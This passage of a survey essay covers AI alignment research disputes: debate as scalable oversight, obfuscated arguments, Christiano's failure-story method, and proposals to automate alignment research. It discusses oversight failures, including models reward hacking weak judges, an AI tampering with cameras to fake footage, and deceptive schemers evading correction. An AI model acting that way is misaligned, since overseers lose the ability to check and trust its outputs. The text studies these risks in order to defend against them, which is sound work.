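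The argument over GPT-4 is the best example so far of a dispute about goals. If success means a function that judges outcomes about as well as an average person, MIRI's researchers could agree that GPT-4 came close and remain just as worried. Barnett never said that GPT-4 met the other possible standard, an AI that reliably acts on those judgements. Much of the remaining disagreement is about what some essays meant, several of them more than ten years old, and no experiment on AI can settle that. The two sides also disagree about how hard it is to make an AI care, and the experiments of 2026 do provide evidence on that question.

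## Debate: a dispute with a stated mathematical goal

The researchers who proposed debate defined its goal more precisely than anyone had defined the goals of the other agendas. They proved a theorem about what debate could achieve in principle, and when debates between people went wrong, researchers could identify which of the theorem's assumptions had failed. Other researchers have tested debate against a looser standard, which it has often met.

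### The debate game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a game in which two AIs each answer the same question. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. One AI wins exactly when the other loses, and both learn by playing many times.

Suppose the question is where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice says the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate doesn't cover other considerations, such as the beaches, because it follows a single line of argument to a point the judge can settle. Alice would have lost if she had switched to Hawaii halfway through, since Bali was a good enough reply to Alaska.

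The proposal depends on the claim that, in this game, lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues said that only experiments could show whether this holds in a particular setting. To find out what the game could do in principle, they replaced the human with a program H that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. Alone, such a judge can answer the questions in a class called P. If one AI gives it a solution to check, it can handle NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check but may be hard to find. In a debate on question q, Alice can win if

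∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1

In words, she has an opening statement x₀ such that, whatever Bob replies (x₁), she has an answer (x₂), and so on until H decides in her favor. If the number of statements can grow polynomially too, debates like this can decide every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Computer scientists generally believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP.

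One example is counting the prime numbers below a 100-digit number. Nobody could go through them all, but the judge can tell whether a single number is prime. Alice states the total and how many of the primes are in the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her figure for at least one half is wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After about 330 rounds only one number is left, and the judge checks it.

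Bob can do this only if he knows the true count for each half, which is about as hard as the original question. The theorem therefore assumes both debaters have unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues called the result an analogy and didn't expect real AI to solve everything in PSPACE.

"AI Safety via Debate" also reports a small experiment in which two AIs took turns revealing pixels of a handwritten digit to a weak image classifier. With six pixels revealed in total, debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. So from the beginning, debate had two measures of success, a theorem about which questions it can answer and a count of how often it helps a weak judge.

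### Obfuscated arguments

Christiano and the researcher Beth Barnes later tested debate with human debaters. In *Debate update*, they give their ultimate goal as a mechanism that lets people "learn anything that a machine learning model knows". The mechanism should favour the right answer to any problem that a model can solve efficiently, and it should need only a manageable number of human judgements. They wanted this because a misaligned model that recommends a dangerous plan knows what the plan will do, so a supervisor who knew everything the model knew could reject the plan.

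The debates were mostly about physics problems. Dishonest debaters found several tricks, and new rules dealt with most of them. For example, a debater could make an ambiguous statement and decide later what the statement had meant. With AI debaters, the remedy is to save a copy of the debater at that moment and let the opponent question the copy, which has no access to the rest of the debate.

They had no remedy for one trick, the obfuscated argument. The dishonest debater builds a long argument with a few false steps, so that neither debater knows where they are. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is wrong, but can only say that each step has a small chance of being the mistake. A dishonest debater can make the same complaint about a long argument that is correct. In both cases the judge sees a complicated argument and an opponent who insists that it contains an error somewhere.

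Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number made by multiplying two large primes. Two debaters argue over whether it has any prime factors other than itself. The honest debater runs a test that quickly shows a number is not prime without finding its factors, and gives a proof that the test works. The dishonest debater picks some number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and that it has none above X. At least one of these claims is false, but the honest debater would have to factor the number to know which. The dishonest debater can answer that the honest proof also contains a false step, which is just as hard to find.

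They didn't think this example would fool a careful judge, because proving that a test works is visibly easier than factoring a huge number. The physics arguments worried them more. As far as they could tell, someone could build an obfuscated argument for the wrong answer to every physics question they had studied. To build one, the debater chooses a subclaim that sounds like something an honest debater would say, is probably true if the answer is right, and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater argues that the subclaim supports the answer, then defends the subclaim in the same way. After many repetitions, the debater either is defending something true or has been allowed to assume a lot of useful falsehoods.

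Barnes and Christiano had earlier extended the theorem from PSPACE to NEXP, which includes problems with exponentially long proofs. They had hoped that debate could confirm any answer supported by an argument people can follow step by step, no matter how long, but they now called this hope overly optimistic. If the debaters are limited to polynomial time, they wrote, people can trust only conclusions in MA, the class of problems whose entire proof a coin-flipping judge can check in polynomial time. Debate might still handle arguments too long for an unaided person if they are small compared with the computation used in training.

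They believed many important decisions have no such argument. Long experience can justify an expert in being 90% sure of something, even if the expert can't write out a case in which a layperson can check every step.

### Does debate help a weaker judge?

Sam Bowman, who worked on debate at Anthropic, described a more experimental programme in his 2023 workshop talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*. The goal was a method for using language models to answer factual questions correctly when no human could otherwise answer them (Bowman, 2023). He called the programme a fork of the older ideas and warned that other people in AI safety might mean something different by "debate". His long-term goal was nearly as ambitious as Barnes and Christiano's, but experiments in this tradition measure only whether debate makes a weaker judge more accurate than the alternatives do.

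*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes et al., 2024) reported the best-known positive result. Two language models read a science-fiction story of several thousand words and argued for different answers to a question about it. The judge could see none of the story except short quotations that a program had checked against the text. The comparison was consultancy, in which one model argues for a single answer while the judge asks it questions. The consultant was assigned the wrong answer half the time.

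| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

Each question had two possible answers, so guessing would have been right half the time. Khan and colleagues also made the models more persuasive by generating up to 16 versions of each argument and keeping the one a judge would probably like best. This made judges more accurate in debates and less accurate in consultancies. The result is some of the best evidence for the 2018 claim about lying, at least for questions about stories.

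Later that year, *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images, with weaker language models as judges. Debate beat consultancy on every kind of task when the consultant was assigned a side at random. But when the judge could see all the material, debate didn't consistently beat asking the judge to answer directly.

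A consultant that has to argue for something false half the time is also rather easy to beat. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that other researchers have criticized this kind of consultancy as a benchmark. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, therefore let each model argue for what it believed. One model solved a coding or logic problem and defended its solution, and in the debates a second model criticized that solution. The critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairings of models, by 7 to 16 points on a measure that weights right and wrong solutions equally. It made no difference in the other two, where the critic was no better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions and the judge tended to summarize the criticism without checking it.

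Elasky and colleagues found that one round of criticism brought nearly all the benefit and that rebuttals added no measurable benefit. In the 2018 theorem, debate's power depends on a long exchange of replies, so this success is not evidence that the theorem's mechanism works in practice.

People may benefit more from debate than AI judges do. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran experiments with 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments, and arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief about the topic. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, which still isn't much better than the 50% expected from guessing between two answers. Consultancy brought no improvement. Results for AI judges varied. In one setting, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%,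 while Claude Sonnet 4 seemed to get worse.

Most of these experiments used models that hadn't been trained to debate. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. Without a critic, the model soon learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. The model's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a model rewarded using the true answers. But the critic also learned to exploit the judge by writing longer and longer criticisms, until the researchers limited it to 150 words.

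A recent result casts some doubt on Khan and colleagues' finding about persuasiveness. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that arguing for the truth gave language models less of an advantage than it gave human persuaders, and suggests that this advantage may shrink as AI gets more persuasive. However, nobody argued the other side in those conversations, so they resemble consultancy more than debate.

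### Passing one standard and failing the other

Suppose a judge answers 60 of 100 questions correctly without help and 88 with debate. By the experimental standard, this is a clear success. Now suppose the 12 questions the judge still gets wrong are the ones on which a dishonest debater can use an obfuscated argument. By Barnes and Christiano's standard, the same protocol fails, because lying wins on a whole class of questions, and an AI trained to win will learn to lie on them.

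Khan and colleagues' experiment was very unlikely to reveal such a class. A debater who knows that a claim about a short story is false can usually quote the sentence that contradicts it, which leaves little room for a mistake that neither side can find. In the discussion of *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), Geoffrey Irving, by then at the UK AI Security Institute, wrote that experiments since the 2018 proposal had been too underpowered to detect the problem. Barnes wanted future experiments to test whether the judge got the right answer "with very high reliability". She argued that researchers who aim only to beat a baseline by a statistically significant margin need many examples, so each one has to be cheap and shallow.

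### Prover-estimator debate

Theorists still looked for a guarantee, but one that covers debaters with limited computing power. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* compares this aim to cryptography, where designers prove a protocol secure under clearly stated assumptions that fit real computers reasonably well.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) provided one such guarantee. Suppose an AI reviews the research on whether caffeine helps students learn, which takes many small judgements, such as whether a study has obvious flaws. One debater, Alice, writes out every step. The other, Bob, points to a step he thinks is wrong, and a person checks only that one. An honest debater needs little more computation than the task itself requires. But Alice has to write out the entire argument in steps a person can judge, which could be as long as all the text a language model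 trains on. If the debaters save work by expanding only the disputed parts, the problem of obfuscated arguments returns.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, changed what Bob has to do. He no longer has to find the mistake, only to say how likely each part of the argument is to be true. The debate goes as follows:

1. Alice, the prover, answers the question. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that the answer is "yes".
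2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability for each subclaim.
4. The judge compares these with Bob's earlier probability for the whole claim. If they are inconsistent in the direction Alice predicted, she gains and Bob loses. If she predicted the wrong direction, she loses.
5. Alice picks a subclaim on which she thinks Bob is wrong, and the process repeats with higher stakes.
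6. In the last round, a person judges the remaining claim directly.

Suppose Alice claims that a hard-to-factor number is prime. She divides the possible factors into 100 ranges and says that none of them contains a factor. Bob knows that at least one range contains a factor, but not which. Under the old rules he had to pick one, with perhaps a 1% chance of being right. Now he can give each range a 1% chance of containing a factor. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, so the range she picks probably contains none, and Bob's estimate for it is off by only one percentage point. If she splits that range into another 100, the error shrinks to a hundredth of a point. Her reward depends on the size of his error, so she earns almost nothing by lying.

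Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the protocol is sound and complete. Soundness means that for any dishonest strategy Alice uses, Bob has a strategy that keeps her average reward low without needing much more computation than hers. Completeness means that an honest Alice can secure a reward whatever Bob does, provided that she knows the answers to her own subclaims and her argument is stable. If training reaches the right equilibrium, Alice should therefore correctly answer nearly all questions that have arguments of this kind.

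An argument is stable if small errors about the subclaims can't add up to a large error about the conclusion. In the definition Brown-Cohen and colleagues now use, an error of at most ε in the probability of each subclaim may change the probability of the conclusion by at most ρε, for some fairly small number ρ. Suppose a conclusion holds if most of 99 published papers support it. If 66 do, 17 of them would have to be wrong to overturn it, so ρ is 66/17, or about 4. If Bob understates the probability of each supporting paper by one percentage point, he can lower the probability of the conclusion by at most about 4 points. If only 50 papers support the conclusion, a single error overturns it, so ρ is 50 and the same understatements can lower the probability by 50 points. In a proof with 99 steps that all have to be correct, ρ is 99.

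Stability matters only for completeness. If honest arguments are unstable, the protocol fails to reward some correct answers, but it still doesn't reward lies. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also show how to make an argument stable by collecting many independent pieces of evidence for each claim. With this method, safety does depend on the evidence being independent, which the protocol doesn't check. Soundness shows only that a good strategy for Bob exists. The proof's procedure for constructing that strategy requires knowing the true answers, so nobody could run it.

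The original main theorem contained an error, which a July 2026 revision with three new co-authors corrected. A few months later, *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) replaced the protocol with a simpler one for the same class of problems. Bob wins if he shows that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors; otherwise, he picks a subclaim to challenge. Suppose Alice says that 66 of the 99 papers support her, but the majority are actually against her. She must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66, so if Bob picks one of them at random, he has about a one-in-four chance of catching a false claim. If the argument has three levels like this, his chance is at least one in 64 (4³), even though the complete argument has almost a million parts.

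Honesty is now the best strategy on every question, whereas the 2025 result held only on average. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgement as a black box, using people's answers to questions but no information about how they reach them. All the earlier theory treated human judgement this way.

| Protocol | What the honest debater needs | Main limit |
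|---|---|---|
| Original debate (2018) | Unlimited computing power | No real debater has it |
| Doubly-efficient debate (2023) | Little more than the task requires | Someone has to write out the whole argument |
| Prover-estimator debate (2025) | Not much more than the opponent has | Honest arguments must be stable; holds on average |
| Li and colleagues (2026) | An amount that grows with ρ at each level | Honest arguments must be stable |

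### Should the result change anyone's mind?

Barnes was impressed by the 2025 mathematics, but she didn't think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She also found the phrase "avoiding obfuscation" in the title a bit misleading. She thought the problem could turn out to be manageable in two ways. Obfuscated arguments might be rare in practice, either because they are hard to construct or because most of a model's knowledge can be supported by short, stable arguments. Or someone might design a protocol that can detect when the debaters could have found a flaw if one existed. The new theorem established neither, and Irving agreed with her.

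The researcher Jacob Pfau asked Barnes why she wasn't more persuaded. He suggested that most people who knew about the problem should change their views significantly, unless they had already realized that it threatened only completeness. Barnes replied that she had always seen it that way. She said her original question was how to tell some honest arguments from obfuscated ones, and that anyone can get soundness by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. As far as she could see, the new protocol didn't solve the examples that she and Christiano had published.

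Even here, people had different ideas of what solving the problem meant. Some took it to mean that false claims stop winning debates, while Barnes took it to mean that true claims win in cases where they previously couldn't. But they had separate words for the two properties and needed only a few comments to find the difference.

Other readers questioned the assumptions. One asked what happens if Alice knows where a flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving answered that the two have access to the same knowledge, for example because they are copies of one model, and admitted that the paper should have said so explicitly. Another asked about judges with a systematic bias, such as always doubting claims that sound negative. Irving called this a big issue, because biased judgements could make the result unsafe even if the debate worked perfectly.

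### Did the explicit goal help?

This dispute shows few signs of being unproductive. Christiano helped write the 2018 theorem and then helped explain why it didn't carry over to real debaters. Theorists answered with narrower theorems, Barnes said what was still missing, and Irving agreed. The goal of learning anything a model knows also made failure easy to recognize, since one general recipe for obfuscated arguments was enough to count against debate. Ought's experiments on amplification had no comparable threshold, so people on both sides kept their views.

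Mathematical training helps people settle mathematical questions, but it settles a dispute only if they also agree that the theorem describes what they want. Many of the people who argued about agent foundations and the assistance game had this training and still disagreed about what the mathematics was good for. The participants in this dispute may have got along partly because they shared that training, but it would not have been enough by itself.

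The debate researchers may have agreed because they were mostly colleagues, and this explanation is harder to rule out. People concede points much more easily to others who want the same project to succeed. Irving co-wrote the original proposal and the 2025 protocol, had pointed out years earlier that finding the best move might be too hard for real debaters, and commented on drafts of Barnes and Christiano's report. Jonah Brown-Cohen worked on the new theory and on both of Google DeepMind's experiments. Nobody in these exchanges thought the whole approach was hopeless, as Yudkowsky thought amplification was.

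That probably explains why they conceded so readily, but not why the concessions were so specific. Other people can check, correct and build on statements like "only conclusions in MA" and "complete only for stable arguments", and friendly colleagues without an exact goal could not have produced them. The goal left vague how well the theorems describe language models and the people who judge them, and the researchers have made much less progress on that question.

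### Where the disagreement lies

Someone who shares Barnes and Christiano's goal and someone who only wants more accurate judges can both accept Khan and colleagues' figures, and both can accept that no known protocol meets the stricter goal. They would then agree on whether debate meets each goal, so an argument between them about whether debate "works" would be about which goal it should meet.

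The stricter goal rests partly on the belief that a model trained to win will seek out questions where lying helps it win. The 2026 training experiment supports this, since the model without a critic learned to fool a judge that had been fairly reliable at the start. Anyone persuaded by that result has a reason to care about more than average accuracy.

Barnes and Pfau's exchange also depends on what counts as success. If success means that lies don't win, both could accept that the 2025 theorem establishes this, on average and under its assumptions. The theorem doesn't establish success in the sense that the truth wins whenever the model knows it, and the paper never claimed that it did.

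The remaining question is how often real questions have stable arguments. This is a factual question, and nobody in the exchange claimed to know the answer. Pfau suggested testing it with questions about whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another, where the debaters can see the proof and the judge can't. A dishonest debater could offer a different proof that is also correct, so the honest one would have to argue about which proof is more natural. Pfau wasn't sure what independent evidence that one proof is more natural would look like.

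## Full guarantees or stopgaps: the arguments since 2021

While other researchers refined the theory of debate, Christiano adopted a stricter but much less exact standard. In *My research methodology*, Christiano (2021) calls an AI egregiously misaligned if it strategically deceives people and resists their attempts to correct it. Whether most safety techniques prevent this depends on facts nobody knows yet, such as how neural networks change as they get larger. Christiano wanted a competitive training method that would work however those facts turned out.

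### Algorithms and failure stories

In his research, he alternates between thinking of a training method and trying to tell a plausible story in which it produces an AI that is egregiously misaligned or uncompetitive. He rejects the method if he finds one such story, even if he considers the story unlikely.

Christiano's first example is a simple form of training on human feedback. An AI learns to predict what a set of cameras will show after any action it takes. People rate the predicted videos, and the AI then searches for plans whose videos they would rate highly. In the failure story, the AI understands the world better than the raters do and finds a plan that takes over the cameras and makes them show faked footage. The AI chooses this plan because the fake looks better than any real future. Christiano thought something like this was pretty likely to happen eventually, though far from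 certain, and by his standard that was enough to reject the method.

Christiano rejected amplification, his own best-known proposal, because he could describe a case in which it could fail too. Amplification should help, because AI assistants could point out the tampering. But suppose an AI learns from videos to predict events off camera, such as what a nearby computer is doing, through a process too complicated to split into pieces for assistants. People who refuse to use these predictions fall behind rivals who use them. If people do use them, the AI may find a plan that tampers with the cameras through that computer, and the assistants have no way to detect this.

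He next considered searching only for models of the world that a person can understand and that still predict the videos. He imagined an AI that simulates every atom and reads its predictions off the simulation, so that nobody learns how the atoms relate to anything people care about. This story was inconsistent, because a computer can't run a detailed simulation of a world that includes the computer. But a milder version, in which the AI uses concepts that are simpler than human ones or just alien, posed the same problem for the method, so he went back to looking for a better one.

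Christiano put the chance of finding a method that survives this process at 25–50%. He thought a failed search would also be useful, since it would probably turn up simple situations in which misalignment seems inevitable. He expected a surviving method to be backed at best by convincing arguments and some years of failed attempts to find a flaw, not by a proof of safety. Practical work would follow, and it would take far more resources than the theory. He also saw perhaps a 50% chance that there would be no big theoretical insights and only experiments would matter, so he wanted people to do theoretical and experimental research at the same time.

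This standard is demanding but vague. Christiano called the problem statement "incredibly imprecise", because it depends on what makes a story plausible. When Rohin Shah asked how he decides that a story is good enough to reject a method, Christiano answered that he treats a story as plausible until somebody shows that it isn't. In a later review, Ben Pace considered the post the best introduction to Christiano's work, but noted that what counts as a plausible failure or a precise enough algorithm is a judgement call. A method can also pass just because nobody has thought of the story that would rule it out.

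### Five levels of caution

One commenter tried to place the method on a scale:

| Level | When a researcher is satisfied |
|---|---|
| Naive | There is a story about how the method works |
| Typical case | After a hard search for failures, failure doesn't seem the most likely outcome |
| Worst case | After a hard search, nobody can think of a plausible failure |
| Ordinary paranoia | After a hard search, nobody can think of a logically and physically possible failure |
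| Security mindset | There is also an argument, from concrete and very probable premises, that the method won't fail |

The commenter expected many AI companies to stop at the first level and the more careful ones at the second, and put Christiano at the third and, less confidently, MIRI at the fifth. Christiano didn't see much difference between worst-case thinking and ordinary paranoia, since people can keep searching until the remaining failure stories are completely implausible. He thought of the security mindset as a later stage of the same work. After searching for a while without finding a failure story, researchers can ask why there don't seem to be any and try to argue that there can't be.

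Two researchers can agree about every failure story and still disagree about whether a method is good enough, because they hold it to different standards. Christiano gave an example from his time at OpenAI. By early 2018 he thought amplification needed some fundamental additions, but Geoffrey Irving, with whom he mostly discussed this, was never as worried. Christiano attributed the difference partly to Irving's more usual aim of finding something good enough to work in practice.

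### A strange failure or the default

The first version of Christiano's post called egregious misalignment "an extreme and somewhat strange failure mode". One critic found this bizarre, because Christiano agreed that optimizing an AI for almost anything produces misalignment by default. The critic wrote that nobody could yet write code that avoids the problem, but a newcomer might conclude from Christiano's wording that training a giant model to please human raters is safe unless somebody adds strange code.

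Christiano changed the wording but stood by the idea. He compared misalignment to a malicious zip file that makes a computer record its owner's keystrokes and send them to a stranger. Careless software can easily allow this, but it is so far from what the programmer wanted that good software should be able to prevent it in every case. Another commenter pointed out that most conceivable bridges would fall down, yet someone can consistently win money by betting that newly finished bridges will stay up. One reply was that this relies on somebody knowing how to sketch a bridge that stays up.

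This was partly a disagreement about the word "default," which can mean what happens with an AI design picked more or less at random, or what happens when companies try to build something useful. Christiano accepted that misalignment was the default in the first sense. The factual disagreement was over whether that made it the default in the second, which he denied.

He thought new alignment techniques might remove 25–50% of the total risk, but more of his disagreement with the critic came from his belief that "winging it" would probably work until early AI systems completely changed the situation. So although his research had one of the strictest standards in the field, he mostly expected people to get by on stopgaps. He used the worst-case standard to choose what to work on, and didn't think humanity's survival depended on meeting it.

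### The comparison with cryptography

Christiano defended a method based on stories by citing the early days of modern cryptography. Researchers began by telling stories about how someone might learn a secret, and only gradually arrived at exact definitions of security. Wei Dai said the comparison had made him a lot more pessimistic, and asked why it hadn't done the same to Christiano. Dai also asked whether Christiano would want "alignment proofs", similar to security proofs, before letting an AI become potentially superintelligent, and what Christiano would do if they weren't feasible.

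Christiano answered that security proofs rule out some kinds of attack and that people usually know about the kinds the proofs don't cover. He took SSH, the standard protocol for logging in to a remote computer, as a test case. After skimming a paper on its security, he guessed that the researchers knew of attacks their model didn't cover. If so, many security failures happen because people don't care enough to prevent attacks that theorists have already described. That would be better news for alignment than if careful experts kept missing things. Christiano admitted that he might become more pessimistic if he reviewed cases where experts' analyses had been wrong in surprising ways.

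Before using a method where failure would be catastrophic, he would want proofs of whatever properties can be proved. But he would also want people to try to provoke bad behaviour, change the training in the worst ways the safety argument permits, and measure how the results change as models grow.

The comparison has a weakness that neither of them mentioned. Cryptographers face real attackers, who regularly show them what they have overlooked. Alignment researchers can't practise against a future superintelligence, so failing to find a flaw for some years would be weaker evidence of security than it is for a widely used code.

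### Christiano and Alfour on what counts as alignment work

In December 2022 Christiano talked on Slack with Gabriel Alfour of Conjecture, an AI safety company. Alfour was pessimistic, partly because he thought competition would push developers to neglect safety. Christiano forecast that 5–50% of total investment would go to alignment, depending on how severe the risks looked, while Alfour forecast 1–5%.

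Christiano soon suspected that they were forecasting different things. He expected Alfour to say of companies' spending, "that's not real alignment". Alfour agreed, and added that it is hard to tell alignment spending from money a company spends to protect its reputation in case of a small accident. Suppose a company puts 20% of its budget into human feedback, interpretability (the study of what happens inside neural networks) and training on difficult cases, and Alfour thinks a tenth of this addresses the real problem. Christiano would record 20% and Alfour 2%, and both forecasts would be correct.

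They spent much of the conversation finding out why Alfour would exclude so much. In Christiano's simplified plan, a planning AI proposes actions and a supervising AI helps people judge them. Alfour imagined a case where the supervising AI could judge plans only up to a day ahead, and the planning AI then learned to plan years ahead and got a disastrous plan approved. Christiano asked how the planning AI could learn this without the supervising AI learning it too, since both would be parts of one model and train on the same data.

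Alfour's deeper worry was that the danger might lie outside the model. An AI that searches the internet, keeps notes and uses other programs gradually becomes part of a larger system, which could end up working towards something that neither people nor the AI intended. Christiano agreed that this was possible in principle. He accepted that such a system could disempower humanity even if nothing in the neural network represented that aim, and that the usual techniques, including interpretability, wouldn't help with this.

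But he thought, as he had in 2019, that such problems were mainly for future AIs to solve. He compared worrying about this one now to worrying, before writing was invented, about how it would change human values. In that case, people's descendants would have a long time to deal with the change. Alfour objected that AI systems can learn and change far faster than human cultures. Christiano replied that AIs would also get better at solving the problem faster, so speed alone didn't mean they would lose control of it.

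By the end, Christiano could restate the disagreement about money by saying that companies might invest 20% in alignment, but only in a narrow sense that misses the step most likely to kill people. The two men's forecasts differed largely because they defined alignment work differently, and their definitions differed because they disagreed about where the danger was.

They also disagreed about how companies would respond to evidence. Christiano wanted experiments in which an AI behaves well until it is capable enough to overpower a deliberately weak overseer. He thought such results, together with signs that real systems might be able to take over, would persuade the leading companies to slow down. He expected a delay of one or two years in a typical bad case, or three to six months if the danger looked significant but subtle. Alfour expected companies to answer that laboratory results are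 weak evidence about the AI they have already deployed.

### Leaving alignment research to AI

A more definite version of Christiano's hope that early AI would change the situation is that AI will do the alignment research. People may not be able to find a once-and-for-all solution to alignment by themselves, so Leike (2022), in *alignment mvp*, proposed building an AI that is aligned well enough to speed up research on aligning its more capable successors. The proposal borrows the idea of a minimal viable product, the simplest version of a product that is good enough to use.

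This AI wouldn't need internet access, and it wouldn't have to tell people everything it knew, as long as it was sometimes helpful. Leike observed that judging an idea is often easier than having one, so a model could propose a million ideas and people would only have to recognize the best. He argued that if people can't recognize a good proposal even with AI assistance, they won't adopt good proposals from human researchers either. The main downside he saw was that a very similar system might speed up AI progress more than alignment.

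OpenAI adopted a version of this plan in 2023. AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023) describes a team led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever. Within four years, the team aimed to build a trustworthy, roughly human-level AI researcher and use it to solve the rest of the problem. *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do* calls automating safety research the main plan of many AI companies.

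In 2021, during a series of long conversations MIRI held with other researchers, Ngo suggested that an AI could be good enough at alignment research to save the world without being able to destroy it. Yudkowsky rejected this, arguing that a system that does such powerful work is dangerous because of the work, whatever method it uses. He compared asking for a safely weak AI that could do it to asking for "nonwet water".

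He also accused optimists of switching examples. He said they picture an AI that designs molecular factories when asked how powerful it will be, but one that gives a mathematician a hint about a theorem when asked how safe it will be. Here a participant in the dispute is complaining about unclear success criteria, and his test is fair for any plan because the same AI has to be both powerful enough and safe enough. A reader of the wider debate observed that both sides made this kind of complaint, with Christiano repeatedly asking MIRI for more concrete problems and Yudkowsky and Soares repeatedly asking everyone else for more concrete solutions.

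Shah, who took part in the same conversations, explained how a stopgap could be enough. He argued that many methods don't solve alignment but do raise the level of intelligence at which an AI becomes deadly. A stopgap succeeds if AI can do something decisive, such as solving the remaining alignment problems, before it reaches that level. Yudkowsky thought that known methods would fail long before AI became that useful. Shah thought there was a reasonable chance that they wouldn't, and wished the conversations had spent more time on whether AI could do alignment research safely.

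### Soares on imitating a researcher

Soares and Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, did discuss this in late 2022. Karnofsky wrote up the exchange in *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty*, and Soares approved the result. They first agreed on what would make an AI dangerous. It has to be powerful enough to disempower humanity, pursue things that help with almost any goal, such as gaining resources and avoiding shutdown, and not reliably avoid actions that are obviously unintended and harmful.

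Soares and Karnofsky then considered a training process that Karnofsky had picked because it seemed relatively safe. In this process, developers make a model about a thousand times larger than GPT-3 and train it to predict text until it can do excellent alignment research. They then train it further, in about ten rounds, to act exactly like one particular alignment researcher, called Alice. Both men agreed that a completely faithful imitation of Alice would be safe, but Soares was about 85% confident in his argument that the model actually produced would be dangerous.

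He argued that most of Alice's behaviour is easy to predict from examples, but her best research isn't, because it puts her in situations nobody has faced before. To predict what she does there, the AI has to learn the habits that let her make progress, such as asking what she is really trying to achieve, removing obstacles and keeping her options open. These habits appear throughout human writing.

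Alice's behaviour contains much less that would teach the AI exactly what makes her a decent person. She doesn't murder people to fund her research, but neither would a patient schemer who secretly wanted to fill the world with paperclips, because murder would be a bad way to achieve that, so the AI doesn't have to learn the difference from her behaviour. Soares also thought that an AI that is bad at gaining power can notice and improve, whereas nothing corrects an idea of decency that is slightly wrong.

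Karnofsky thought this was possible but much less likely than Soares did. He said his plans depended on the probability that a process like this would produce safe and powerful AI. If it was at least 20%, people might simply get lucky with the first powerful systems, and some extra work could improve the odds. If it was 10% or less, they would need a breakthrough in interpretability, a fundamentally better way of training AI, or something else just as big.

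Soares has a related objection to gradual plans in general. In *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*, he expects a "sharp left turn", when an AI's abilities suddenly start to work in many new areas and its alignment doesn't keep up. Good behaviour observed before this point would then be poor evidence of how the AI would behave afterwards.

### Wentworth on ignorant clients

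John Wentworth's objection in *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023) applies even if the AI isn't dangerous. Wentworth starts from a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert to draw seven red lines, all perpendicular to each other and some in green ink. Clients who don't understand a subject can't tell good experts from bad ones. They may also fail to notice that the work has gone wrong, and then they can't improve it by trial and error.

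In Wentworth's main example, somebody asks a language model whether people will be happy with the results of a plan it has proposed. Other staff examine the model's internals and find, correctly, that it isn't trying to deceive anyone. It is only predicting what text usually follows such a question. Their boss concludes that the answer must be trustworthy, although it has nothing to do with whether people will be happy. Wentworth expected real mistakes to be subtler. He advised people who hope to hand alignment over to AI to become better at it themselves first, and thought even partial expertise would help.

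A reviewer of the essay replied, much as Leike had argued, that it is easier to understand an idea than to invent it. If this were mostly false, a person who solved alignment would be unable to convince anybody. But understanding may be only slightly easier. In a discussion of Yudkowsky's "AGI Ruin", one participant recalled translators who complained about correcting machine translations, because they had to redo the whole translation to know whether it was right. *Training AI to do alignment research we don’t already know how to do* compares the difficulty to that of judging an argument between Christiano and Yudkowsky about how suddenly AI would improve. Both made reasonable points, and in 2021 many readers couldn't tell who was right.

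People can accept some of this and still want AI to do much of the work. On the Alignment Forum, where Leike's essay appeared as *a minimal viable product for alignment*, one researcher wrote that a significant part of their optimism came from weak AI systems that help with alignment. The researcher also saw many ways for delegation to fail, and considered getting good research out of early AI "comparably important" to doing the research in advance.

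### Which research people can check

In 2025 Carlsmith tried to separate the parts of alignment research that people can judge from the parts they can't. He discusses an AI that safely performs every intellectual task in alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. Building this AI is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, so people who could build the superintelligence without AI help could also build this AI. They might also be able to build it when they can't build the superintelligence.

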